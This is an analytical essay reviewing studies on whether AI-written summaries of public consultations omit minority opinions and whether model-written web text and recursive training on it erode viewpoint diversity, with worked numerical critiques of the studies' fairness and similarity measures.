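A summary of a public consultation is easier to check for lost opinions than an essay or a chatbot's answer, because all the comments it should represent are on file. Anyone with enough time can count the people who objected and see whether the summary mentions them. An omission can also do more harm, because officials may read only the summary before deciding on a proposal.

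### What makes a summary fair

In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call a summary fair if it doesn't under-represent any group whose texts it condenses. They start with texts from known groups, such as tweets that favour different parties or reviews with different star ratings, and calculate each group's share of the words. A program then estimates each group's share of the summary's content.

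*Ratio fairness* means that a group's share of the summary should match its share of the source. *Equal fairness* means that every group should get the same amount of space, however small the group is. Zhang and colleagues used ratio fairness in their experiments.

Their binary unfair rate is the percentage of summaries that are unfair to at least one group. If pᵢ is a group's share of the source and qᵢ is its share of the summary, the summary is unfair to that group when qᵢ < τpᵢ. They normally set the tolerance τ to 0.8, so a group that wrote half the source needs at least 40 per cent of the summary. The unfair error rate is the average shortfall,

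UER = (1/r) Σ max(0, pᵢ − qᵢ),

where r is the number of groups.

By this standard, about 75 per cent of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair to at least one group, compared with 39 per cent for Yelp. The Amazon reviews had five groups, one for each star rating, and the Yelp reviews had three. A summary that covers more groups has more chances to be unfair to one of them, so the two rates aren't comparable.

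People don't necessarily write fairer summaries than language models. When Zhang and colleagues assigned content to groups by matching words, 95 per cent of human summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, compared with 68 per cent of GPT-3.5's. A second matching method also favoured GPT-3.5, while a third slightly favoured people. Adding a definition of fairness to GPT-3.5's instructions helped only a little, lowering the share of unfair summaries for one set of tweets from 51 to 47 per cent. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) applied both standards, among others, to 13 models' summaries of political news and found that medium-sized models often did better than larger ones.

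### Five opponents among a hundred

Suppose 100 residents send the council equally long comments about closing the main street on Saturdays, 95 for the closure and 5 against. A model writes this summary:

> Residents welcome the Saturday closure. Many expect cleaner air, safer crossings and more trade, while several ask for extra benches, better signs and reliable bus connections.

The summary reads well and has 24 different words out of 25, but it omits the five opponents. A second version adds the sentence "Five oppose it, fearing lost customers and slower ambulances."

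The next table compares the two versions. Each sentence's words count toward the side whose opinion it describes. A hypothetical judge scores how well the summary represents each comment, giving 0.65 if the summary covers it and 0.25 if not.

| Measure | Opponents omitted | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Average representation score | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gap between supporters' and opponents' scores | 0.40 | 0 |
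| Binary test, ratio fairness | Unfair to opponents | Unfair to supporters |
| Unfair error rate, ratio fairness | 0.025 | 0.107 |
| Unfair error rate, equal fairness | 0.250 | 0.118 |
| Effective number of stances, by share of words | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| Coverage of stances | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The version that omits the opponents has a slightly higher type-token ratio. The average representation score hardly changes, because the opponents count for only 5 per cent of it. The omission is obvious from coverage and from a comparison of the two sides' scores.

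The unfair error rate under ratio fairness ranks the two summaries the wrong way round. The second gives the opponents 9 of its 34 words, or 26 per cent, although they wrote only 5 per cent of the comments, and the measure scores this as a larger fault than leaving them out. Four more words about the supporters would let the second summary pass the binary test, but a very short summary may have no room to mention a small minority without failing that test.

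Automatic word matching could also miss the omission. Suppose all 25 words of the first summary occur in supporters' comments, but only two of them, "Saturday" and "closure", occur in opponents' comments. A program that credits shared words to both sides counts 25 matches for supporters and 2 for opponents. The opponents' share is then 2 of 27, or 7 per cent, which is above the 4 per cent they need, so the summary passes as fair. Many of the embeddings tested on Polis and Remesh comments mostly reflected topic rather than opinion. Such embeddings would have a similar weakness here, because both sides are writing about the same street.

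Zhang and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance to 0 when every group only needs to appear in the summary. But their formula then also accepts a summary that omits a group, because a share of 0 isn't less than 0.

### Ratings by 4,500 people

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) scores representation much as the imaginary judge does, but bases the scores on people's ratings. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, such as whether to accept more refugees and how to improve tipping. Five language models summarized samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a question and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including how well it reflected their perspective.

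General-purpose language models predicted these ratings poorly, with correlations below 0.4. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model on the ratings, and its predictions reached an average correlation of about 0.48. They used it to score summaries by 18 models, comparing each summary with every opinion it was meant to represent.

To study minority opinions, the researchers asked 1,000 new people about US tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. They used two definitions of a minority: people who thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and opinions whose embeddings were unusually far from those of similar opinions.

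Both kinds of minority scored lower than everyone else. For people who considered themselves a minority, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For isolated opinions, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across the ten original questions, isolated opinions scored 0.036 lower on average, compared with 0.001 lower for random groups of the same size.

These scores run from 0 to 1 but represent a range of eight points on the rating scale, which the researchers extended to include comparisons between summaries. A gap of 0.036 is therefore about 0.3 points on the original five-point scale. An average gap this small could still result from complete omissions. If omitting an opinion lowers its score by 0.40, as in the street example, summaries that omitted one isolated opinion in eleven and covered everything else equally well would produce a gap of 0.036.

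Neither definition identifies people on the less popular side of a question. Participants judged whether they were in a minority without seeing anyone else's answer. One who said they were wrote only that they weren't sure about tariffs and that more data was needed, which many others had also said. On tariffs, the researchers looked for isolated opinions separately among those who expected good effects, bad effects or neither. Whether someone counted as a minority therefore depended on how unusual their reasons were for their side, regardless of how popular that side was.

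Of all the people in the two groups, fewer than 10 per cent belonged to both. One person with an isolated opinion said that tariffs restart conversations about race, and another described using AI to brew kombucha. A policymaker might want to know about the first but would have little use for the second. Participants in the tariff survey also gave their stance, so comparing scores by stance would show more directly whether the summaries underrepresent the less popular side.

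The judge model may also cause part of the gap by giving unusual or hesitant opinions lower scores even when a summary covers them. Random groups don't test for this, because their members are no more unusual or hesitant than anyone else.

### Canada's consultation on AI

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examines the Canadian government's published summaries of a public consultation on its AI strategy. The government used language models to classify the responses, and people reviewed the work at several stages. Mahajan compared 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust with the official six-sentence summary of each topic.

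The coverage score in this study is the cosine similarity between a person's response and the closest sentence in the summary. It averaged 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. When six random responses replaced the summary, the averages rose to 0.565 and 0.579. The official summaries scored about two standard deviations below the random sets, which suggests that roughly one random set in 50 would score as low, although Mahajan reports p < 0.001. Random responses also have a stylistic advantage, since residents' answers are likely to sound more like each other than like policy prose.

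Mahajan classifies respondents as effectively excluded if their scores are more than one standard deviation below the average, which gives 16.9 per cent of respondents on education and 15.3 per cent on trust. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16 per cent of scores are that low, so almost any summary, good or bad, would seem to exclude about this many people.

Mahajan grouped the responses by embedding and had a language model name each group. The exclusion rate varied widely between groups. It was 88 per cent for "Distrust in technology and oversight", 79 per cent for "Critique of Educational Technology Implementation" and 0 per cent for "Workforce Skills for Digital Economy".

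Mahajan concludes that exclusion is concentrated among dissenters, but there are exceptions. Only 0.7 per cent of the group "Scepticism towards AI in education" counted as excluded, while half of "Trust through Transparency and Regulation" did. The trust summary also includes a sentence about strong scepticism and demands for strict regulation, so it may represent some people in the distrustful group who worded their position differently.

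A separate check compared positions, using GPT-4o mini to assess whether the summary represented both sides in three pairs of groups with very different responses on education. It did for two pairs. For the third, the summary covered workforce skills but not the criticism of educational technology. The 173 critics made up 7 per cent of the respondents, so this omission is better evidence of a lost minority view than the similarity scores are, although it depends on one model's assessment.

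Mahajan also found that 77 per cent of the key phrases in the education summary matched phrases in the responses, while only 13 per cent of the phrases in the responses matched any in the summary. Mahajan considers this asymmetry inconsistent with fair compression. But the program extracted 30 phrases from the summary and 2,272 from the responses, so even an excellent summary would have missed most of the phrases in the responses. Nor does the 77 per cent match show that the summary represented the public's views, because a summary can use the public's vocabulary without conveying its objections.

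### Statements that a group can criticize

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine, a system that lets people object to the summary of their opinions. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

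The participants were British adults in groups of about five. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure was as follows:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election selects the best ones.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
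5. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system drafts and selects revised statements in the same way, taking the critiques into account, and the group ranks them again.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In one experiment, participants preferred the system's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a financial incentive, and the comparison did not include a critique stage. Outside judges found the system's statements clearer than the mediators', but no more likely to include the minority view. In other experiments, groups preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time.

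To measure the minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues embedded the opinions and statements and kept only the direction that runs from "disagree" to "agree" on each question. This makes the measure less sensitive to wording than an ordinary cosine, and people's positions on this axis had a correlation of 0.64 with their own ratings of agreement. The researchers then treated each statement's position g as a weighted average,

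g = w m + (1 − w) M,

where m is the minority's position, M is the majority's and w is the minority's weight.

On average, 29 per cent of a group was in the minority. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority is at 1 and the minority at −1, the revision moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28. The critiques therefore gave the minority slightly more influence than its share of the group.

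This is good evidence that a system designed to win broad approval doesn't have to ignore dissenters, but it doesn't show that the system keeps their reasons. A statement at 0.28 might explain both sides' arguments, or it might replace them with a vague sentence that nobody objects to. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) also notes that the minority's influence holds only on average, so a particular group's statement could still leave its dissenters out.

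The participants' own opinions also changed. Support for the majority position grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, and support for the minority position in 20 to 26 per cent. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, groups did not move closer to agreement. A minority may therefore influence the statement and still shrink during the discussion. That could be a good result if its members heard better arguments, but a later survey would show less variety of opinion.

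Some researchers also doubt whether this counts as deliberation. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that participants ranked a model's statements instead of debating with one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which treats consensus as a precondition for good discussion, not its goal.

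The results are also hard to apply to a large consultation. One dissenter makes up 20 per cent of a group of five. If 5 per cent of a town opposes a closure and the council divides residents into random groups of five, about 77 per cent of the groups will have no opponent to point out that the objection is missing.

A model probably couldn't fill in for the absent opponents. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that models wrote on proposed US regulations with comments from the public, and found that the models missed much of the range of concerns that different groups raise. Only 0.8 per cent of the models' claims drew on experience, and about 60 per cent were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent of the public's.

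### Counting opinions before summarizing them

Another approach stops the language model from deciding which opinions to include. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) first extract each film critic's opinion of aspects such as plot and pacing. A fixed formula combines these opinions before a model turns the result into prose. They found that this handled disagreement more consistently across models than letting the model weigh the reviews, although some strong models, including GPT-5, did reasonably well without it.

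The formula selects the set of judgements that differs least from the critics' combined opinions. If it simply adds up the differences, 95 critics who praise a plot outweigh 5 who dislike it, and the minority opinion is dropped before the model starts writing. For a consultation, the formula would have to give the model the number of people on each side.

The British government's Consult tool sorts responses into themes and counts them. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that reviewers left its choice of themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Its overall accuracy was 0.76 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports scores of 0.79 and 0.82 in a later consultation on water, compared with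 0.74 between two human reviewers.

The Scottish evaluation also found that Consult's errors had a "negligible impact" on the ranking of themes. This is reassuring about the common themes but not the rare ones, because if the tool misfiled all five comments on the least common theme, the order of the others could stay the same.

A council could also publish a selection of real comments instead of a summary. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses a rule called justified representation, which requires the selection to include, for every large enough group of like-minded voters, at least one comment the group approves of. A group is usually large enough if its size is at least the number of voters divided by the number of comments selected. With 100 voters and 7 comments, a group needs at least 15 members. The five opponents of the street closure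 would be guaranteed a comment they approve of only if the council published at least 20.

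## New web pages and the models trained on them

Unlike a public consultation, the web has no reference set to check for lost opinions, because nobody knows what people would have published without language models. Researchers can only compare pages from different months, or compare pages that seem model-written with pages that seem human-written.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, made both comparisons and found that new pages had become more alike in content. They suggest that the range of acceptable opinion online may be narrowing. If so, new models could produce a narrower range of opinion too, because web pages are the main source of their training text.

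### A third of new pages

Dolezal and colleagues drew 33 monthly samples of web pages from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with no more than one from any host. They kept the longest paragraph from the oldest archived copy of each page and excluded pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English.

The researchers tested four programs that detect AI text and chose Pangram, which sorts texts into human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. The share classified as AI-assisted or AI-generated rose from about zero before ChatGPT's release to about 35 per cent by the first half of 2025.

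AI text is also common in newer samples, though its share varies by language. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. This figure covers pages of any age and in all languages, which may explain why it is lower than the earlier figure of 35 per cent. Among English-language pages, the share was 32.8 per cent.

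The share was 29.5 per cent on .com addresses but about 6 per cent on the .edu and .gov addresses of American universities and government bodies. It was highest on the least connected sites, which include many small businesses and local organizations.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) covers 490,000 English-language pages and finds the same order, but much lower levels. About one in ten .com pages from 2026 showed signs of AI authorship, compared with about one in a hundred .edu or .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues' correction for detector errors may explain some of the difference in level. Pew found signs of AI authorship in over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, close to Dolezal and colleagues' result. But only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and those pages aren't a random sample of the web.

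These newer figures measure how much AI text there is and where it appears, but not how similar the pages are. The evidence on similarity still ends in May 2025.

### More alike in content, with no clear change in style

Dolezal and colleagues measured similarity of content by turning each text into an embedding and averaging the cosine similarity of up to 10,000 random pairs per month. Pages tended to be more similar in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47, p = 0.004). Pages that Pangram attributed wholly or partly to AI had an average similarity of 0.0701 with one another, compared with 0.0526 for the other pages.

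Style similarity showed no significant rise with the AI share (a correlation of 0.24, p = 0.17).

Dolezal and colleagues also asked American adults what they expected, with about 300 people answering each question. They found that 83.0 per cent leaned towards agreeing that distinct writing styles are disappearing in favour of a uniform voice, while 60.9 per cent leaned towards agreeing that the range of "unique ideas and diverse viewpoints" is shrinking. Agreement was therefore higher for the loss of distinct styles, for which the study found no significant evidence. The second statement combines ideas with viewpoints, so it isn't clear which of the two people thought was shrinking.

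The similarity between AI pages was 33 per cent higher than between other pages, but this doesn't mean that the web as a whole became 33 per cent more alike. If a is the share of AI pages, the average similarity of all pairs is

S = a² × 0.0701 + (1 − a)² × 0.0526 + 2a(1 − a) × c,

where c is the average similarity between an AI page and a human one. Dolezal and colleagues don't report c, although with a = 0.35 such mixed pairs make up 45.5 per cent of all pairs. If c is also 0.0526, the overall average is 4 per cent higher than it would be without AI pages. If c is halfway between the other two figures, it is 12 per cent higher. And if c is only 0.045, the overall average is 2.5 per cent lower, because the AI pages differ from the human ones by more than they resemble each other.

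### Did viewpoints narrow?

Dolezal and colleagues write that the greater similarity of AI text implies that the online "Overton window", the range of opinions people consider acceptable in public debate, may be narrowing. But they did not label the opinions on any page, and their results have other possible explanations.

The most likely explanation is a change in the mix of topics. Random web pages have almost nothing in common; one may advertise a dog-walking service and another may explain a tax form. If two pages on the same topic have a similarity of 0.5 and two pages on different topics have a similarity of 0, an average of 0.0526 means that 10.5 per cent of pairs share a topic, and an average of 0.0701 means that 14.0 per cent do. If people use models mostly for product descriptions and travel guides, the change in topics could explain the whole difference even if no opinions were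 lost.

This is plausible because a set of AI pages will include many more .com pages, and fewer university and government pages, than a set of human pages. Visokay and colleagues did not classify pages by topic, so they don't show how much of the difference in similarity comes from topic. Comparing AI and human pages on the same topic could show this.

Another weakness of the correlation over time is that the AI share rose over the period, so anything else that drifted upwards would correlate with it. For example, pages might have become more similar because the Internet Archive began to collect more pages from online shops. Researchers commonly check for this by removing the trend from both series, or by testing whether months with an unusually large increase in AI text also had an unusually large increase in similarity, but Dolezal and colleagues report neither check.

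Chance alone is a less likely explanation. The study tested six hypotheses, and a strict correction for this would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. The p-value of 0.004 would still be below the threshold, although its calculation assumes that the months are independent.

Dolezal and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6, one of the encoders that did poorly on comments from public deliberations, so even a rise in similarity within one topic would not show that opinions had become more alike.

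Dolezal and colleagues also measured tone, which seems closer to opinion. A program that rates the tone of a text gave AI pages an average positive score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for human pages, and months with more AI text also had more positive pages (a correlation of 0.56). They suggest that large amounts of cheerful text may crowd out dissent, but a text's tone doesn't show which side it takes. "We are delighted that the street will stay open to cars" is cheerful and opposes closing the street. Advertisements are also usually cheerful, so the mix of topics could explain this result as well.

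To measure viewpoint diversity, a researcher would have to choose a disputed question, collect pages about it from each month, and label each page's position and reasons. A random monthly sample of 10,000 pages would probably contain only a few about any one question, so searching for pages on that question would be better than reusing the random samples.

### The result on style

Style may have become less varied even though the rise in style similarity wasn't statistically significant. The style correlation of 0.24, based on 33 months of data, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.54. That range includes the content correlation of 0.47, so the data don't show that content converged more than style did.

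The measure is also narrow. Dolezal and colleagues say in their results that they compared style embeddings, but their methods section describes a comparison of character 3-grams, which are runs of three letters or spaces. The score is the number of different 3-grams that two texts share, divided by the number of different 3-grams that appear in either text.

By this measure, "The shops will lose customers" and "The shops will gain customers" share 21 of 33 runs and score 0.64. "The shops will lose customers" and "Traders can expect their takings to fall" share 2 of 63 and score 0.03. The score therefore depends on spelling and vocabulary, and much of a page's vocabulary comes from its topic. The score would barely change if pages shared a habit such as ending every paragraph with a question. The study is better evidence about repeated wording than about whether web pages have come to sound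 alike, though it is inconclusive about wording too.

### How a rare view drops out

A model trained on web pages learns from the views those pages contain. If it then writes new pages and a later model trains on those, a rare view can disappear.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, used the term "model collapse" for the deterioration of models trained on earlier models' output. One sign of it is that the rarest content in the original distribution, its "tails", disappears first. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, report that Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three kinds of error. A finite sample can omit rare content, a model may be unable to represent the distribution exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model.

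The first kind of error is the easiest to calculate. If a view appears in 1 per cent of documents, the chance that none of 100 randomly chosen documents contains it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A model trained only on such a sample has no example of the view to learn from.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 documents, one of which expresses a rare view. The model then writes 100 new documents, each expressing a view with a probability equal to that view's share of the training documents. The next model is trained on these new documents, and the process repeats. The chance that the rare view has disappeared is about 53 per cent after two rounds and more than 70 per cent after five. Once it disappears, it can't come back, because it is absent from all later training documents. Eventually only one view will be left, with a 1 per cent chance that it is the rare one. This happens even though none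 of the models is biased towards any view.

With a larger sample of 1,000 documents, the chance of missing the view in the first round falls to about 0.004 per cent. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time a simple statistical model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text. It concludes that forgetting takes a long time, at least in such simple cases.

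A developer's filter is more likely to remove a view entirely when few documents express it, however large the training set is. A minority view on nuclear power may appear on many thousands of pages, but the objections to closing one town's main street may appear on only three, and a filter could remove all of them.

### How a low temperature speeds up the loss

The way a model generates text can remove rare views much faster than chance does. At temperature τ, the probability of each option changes from p to

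p^(1/τ) / Σ pᵢ^(1/τ),

where the sum covers all the options. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the formula squares them and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a model has learned that 90 per cent of texts are for a proposal and 10 per cent are against, the squares are 0.81 and 0.01, and the split becomes about 98.8 to 1.2.

If a second model learns this new split exactly and also writes at a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares the probabilities again:

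| | Share against | Effective number of stances | Chance that 100 documents omit the minority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 10% | 1.38 | below 0.01% |
| First model's texts | 1.2% | 1.07 | 29% |
| Second model's texts | 0.015% | 1.00 | 98% |

This decline in the minority's share doesn't depend on chance, so a larger sample would not prevent it. *ForTIFAI* (2025) makes the more general point that when a program favours likely text, its output over-represents common content, even if the model matches its training data perfectly.

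The calculation is exact only if a single word decides the position, such as "yes" or "no" at the start of an answer. But temperature applies to every word, and an essay's position can depend on many of them. The position also depends on the prompt, since someone who asks for the case against a proposal will usually get it at any temperature.

### Six rounds of retraining

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured how repeated training on model-written text affects wording, sentence structure and meaning. They trained a small model, OPT-350M, on texts written by people, had it write new texts, and used those to train a fresh copy of OPT-350M. They repeated this until they had six models, each after the first trained on the previous model's output.

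They did this separately for news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. The next table shows their scores for the original human texts and the texts written by the first and sixth models. Scores are percentages of the highest possible value, and higher scores mean more varied text.

| | People | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, unique three-word phrases | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
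| Stories, sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Stories, meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Abstracts, unique three-word phrases | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Abstracts, sentence structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Abstracts, meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| News summaries, unique three-word phrases | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| News summaries, sentence structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| News summaries, meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |

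Phrases became less varied in every task. Sentence structure lost more than half its variety in stories and nearly three quarters in news summaries, but little in abstracts. The variety of meanings hardly changed except in abstracts, where it fell by 8 per cent. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on a model's output affects the form of texts more than their content.

Much of the loss happened before any model had trained on another model's output. In stories, the share of unique three-word phrases fell by 26.4 percentage points from the human texts to the output of the first model, which had trained only on human writing. It fell by another 5.6 points over the next five rounds. Guo and colleagues say that diversity declined fastest in stories, which is true of sentence structure, but after the first round, phrases lost the most variety in abstracts.

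The way the models generated text probably contributed. Guo and colleagues used temperatures of 0.3 for summaries, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.7 for stories. They also limited the choice of each word to the most likely candidates. For abstracts, these were the fewest words whose probabilities added up to at least half. If one word has a 90 per cent chance and another has 10 per cent, this rule removes the second.

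The stable scores for meaning are weak evidence that content survived. Each summary had to cover a different news article, and each abstract began with a different title and first sentence. These prompts stayed the same in every round and made the texts differ in meaning, regardless of what the models had lost. Guo and colleagues also observed that sentences within a text became less coherent, and text that jumps between subjects can score as varied.

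Summaries of reports on different protests would still differ in meaning even if they all stopped mentioning the protesters' reasons. Testing for lost viewpoints would require asking each model the same disputed question many times and counting the positions and reasons in its answers.

Guo and colleagues' results are almost the reverse of those from the web study, where content became more alike and wording did not change significantly. Both results can hold, since the web study compared random pages whose topics could shift, while Guo and colleagues held the topics fixed. The models also differ. OPT-350M is tiny by current standards, and the number of distinct claims that models make has risen in several families of newer models.

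### Keeping the human text

In the main experiment, each model's output completely replaced the earlier training text, but old web pages don't vanish when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs if developers add model output to the human text instead of replacing it. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, reach a similar conclusion with a statistical model. In their analysis, collapse is unavoidable when models train only on other models' output, but avoidable when model output stays below a certain share of the training data.

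The effect on a minority view depends on how much human text remains in the training data. Suppose again that people are split 90 to 10 and that models write at a temperature of 0.5. If 24 per cent of every training set comes from the previous model and the rest from people, the minority's share settles at about 7.8 per cent instead of falling to almost nothing, because the human text keeps reintroducing the minority view.

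If developers keep everything and each round adds as much model text as there was human text at the start, the minority's share of the collection falls slowly, even though all the original objections are still in it. After nine rounds, human text makes up only a tenth of the total, and the minority's share has fallen to about 1.2 per cent. If model text completely replaces the earlier text each round, the share falls that far in one round.

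This doesn't contradict *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, because its experiments defined collapse differently, as error on test data that grows without limit. The paper lists three other phenomena that people call collapse, including a narrowing to one or a few common types of output. Preventing unlimited growth in error doesn't necessarily prevent these. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites a 2025 reply by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in more realistic training.

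Guo and colleagues also tested a mixture of human and model-written text, using stories. They set aside 60 per cent of the human stories and added a sixth of these to the training text in each round, so that about a fifth of the training text was human-written. This only slightly reduced the loss of variety in phrasing and sentence structure. The effect may have been small because the share of human text was small, since the training text from previous rounds was still discarded.

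Guo and colleagues also removed the 20 per cent of model-written stories that a program rated least acceptable in grammar, which made the loss considerably worse. Developers filter web text in similar ways, and a filter that selects for conventional prose could also remove the opinions of people who write unconventionally, though Guo and colleagues did not measure this.

These calculations also assume that human text always keeps its 90 to 10 split. If writing with a model that favours one side shifts people's own opinions, as it did in the autocomplete experiments, new human text will do less than old human text to preserve the minority view.

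### Several models instead of one

Collapse experiments usually train one model on its own output, whereas text on the web comes from many models. Hodel and West tested whether having several models slows the decline. They divided a collection of Wikipedia articles at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its part and wrote new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies again for the next round. They ran ten rounds and kept the total amount of text the same regardless of the number of copies.

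They used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted a set of original Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each word that actually comes next. A lower score is better.

With the smallest model, OPT-125M, a single copy did best over the first three rounds because it had the most text to learn from, but it then deteriorated quickly. Four copies had the best average score over all ten rounds. With a larger model, which collapsed faster when it trained alone, 16 copies did best. Replacing a tenth of the training text with original articles in each round helped the single copy most, but several copies still did better in the long run.

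Hodel and West suggest that the models correct one another's errors. A model learns little from text that closely matches its own output, while text from a model with different training can restore something the first has lost.

The experiment doesn't show whether rare views survive, because perplexity measures neither the variety of wording nor the variety of content. Perplexity depends on how well a model predicts all the words in the test text, so rare content has little weight. Suppose that 1 per cent of the words express a minority view and that the model's probability for each of them falls to a tenth of what it was. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises by only 2.3 per cent. If the probability falls to a thousandth, perplexity rises by about 7 per cent. A model could therefore lose a rare view almost completely and still have a good score.

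The benefit also depends on how different the models are. Hodel and West count models by their effective number, so 16 equally common models count as 16 however similar they are. Their copies began with separate texts, whereas commercial models learn from much of the same web. Jiang and colleagues found that answers from different models were almost as alike as answers from a single one. If a town's residents write letters with ten brands of chatbot, the number of meaningfully different models they use may be much closer to one than to ten.
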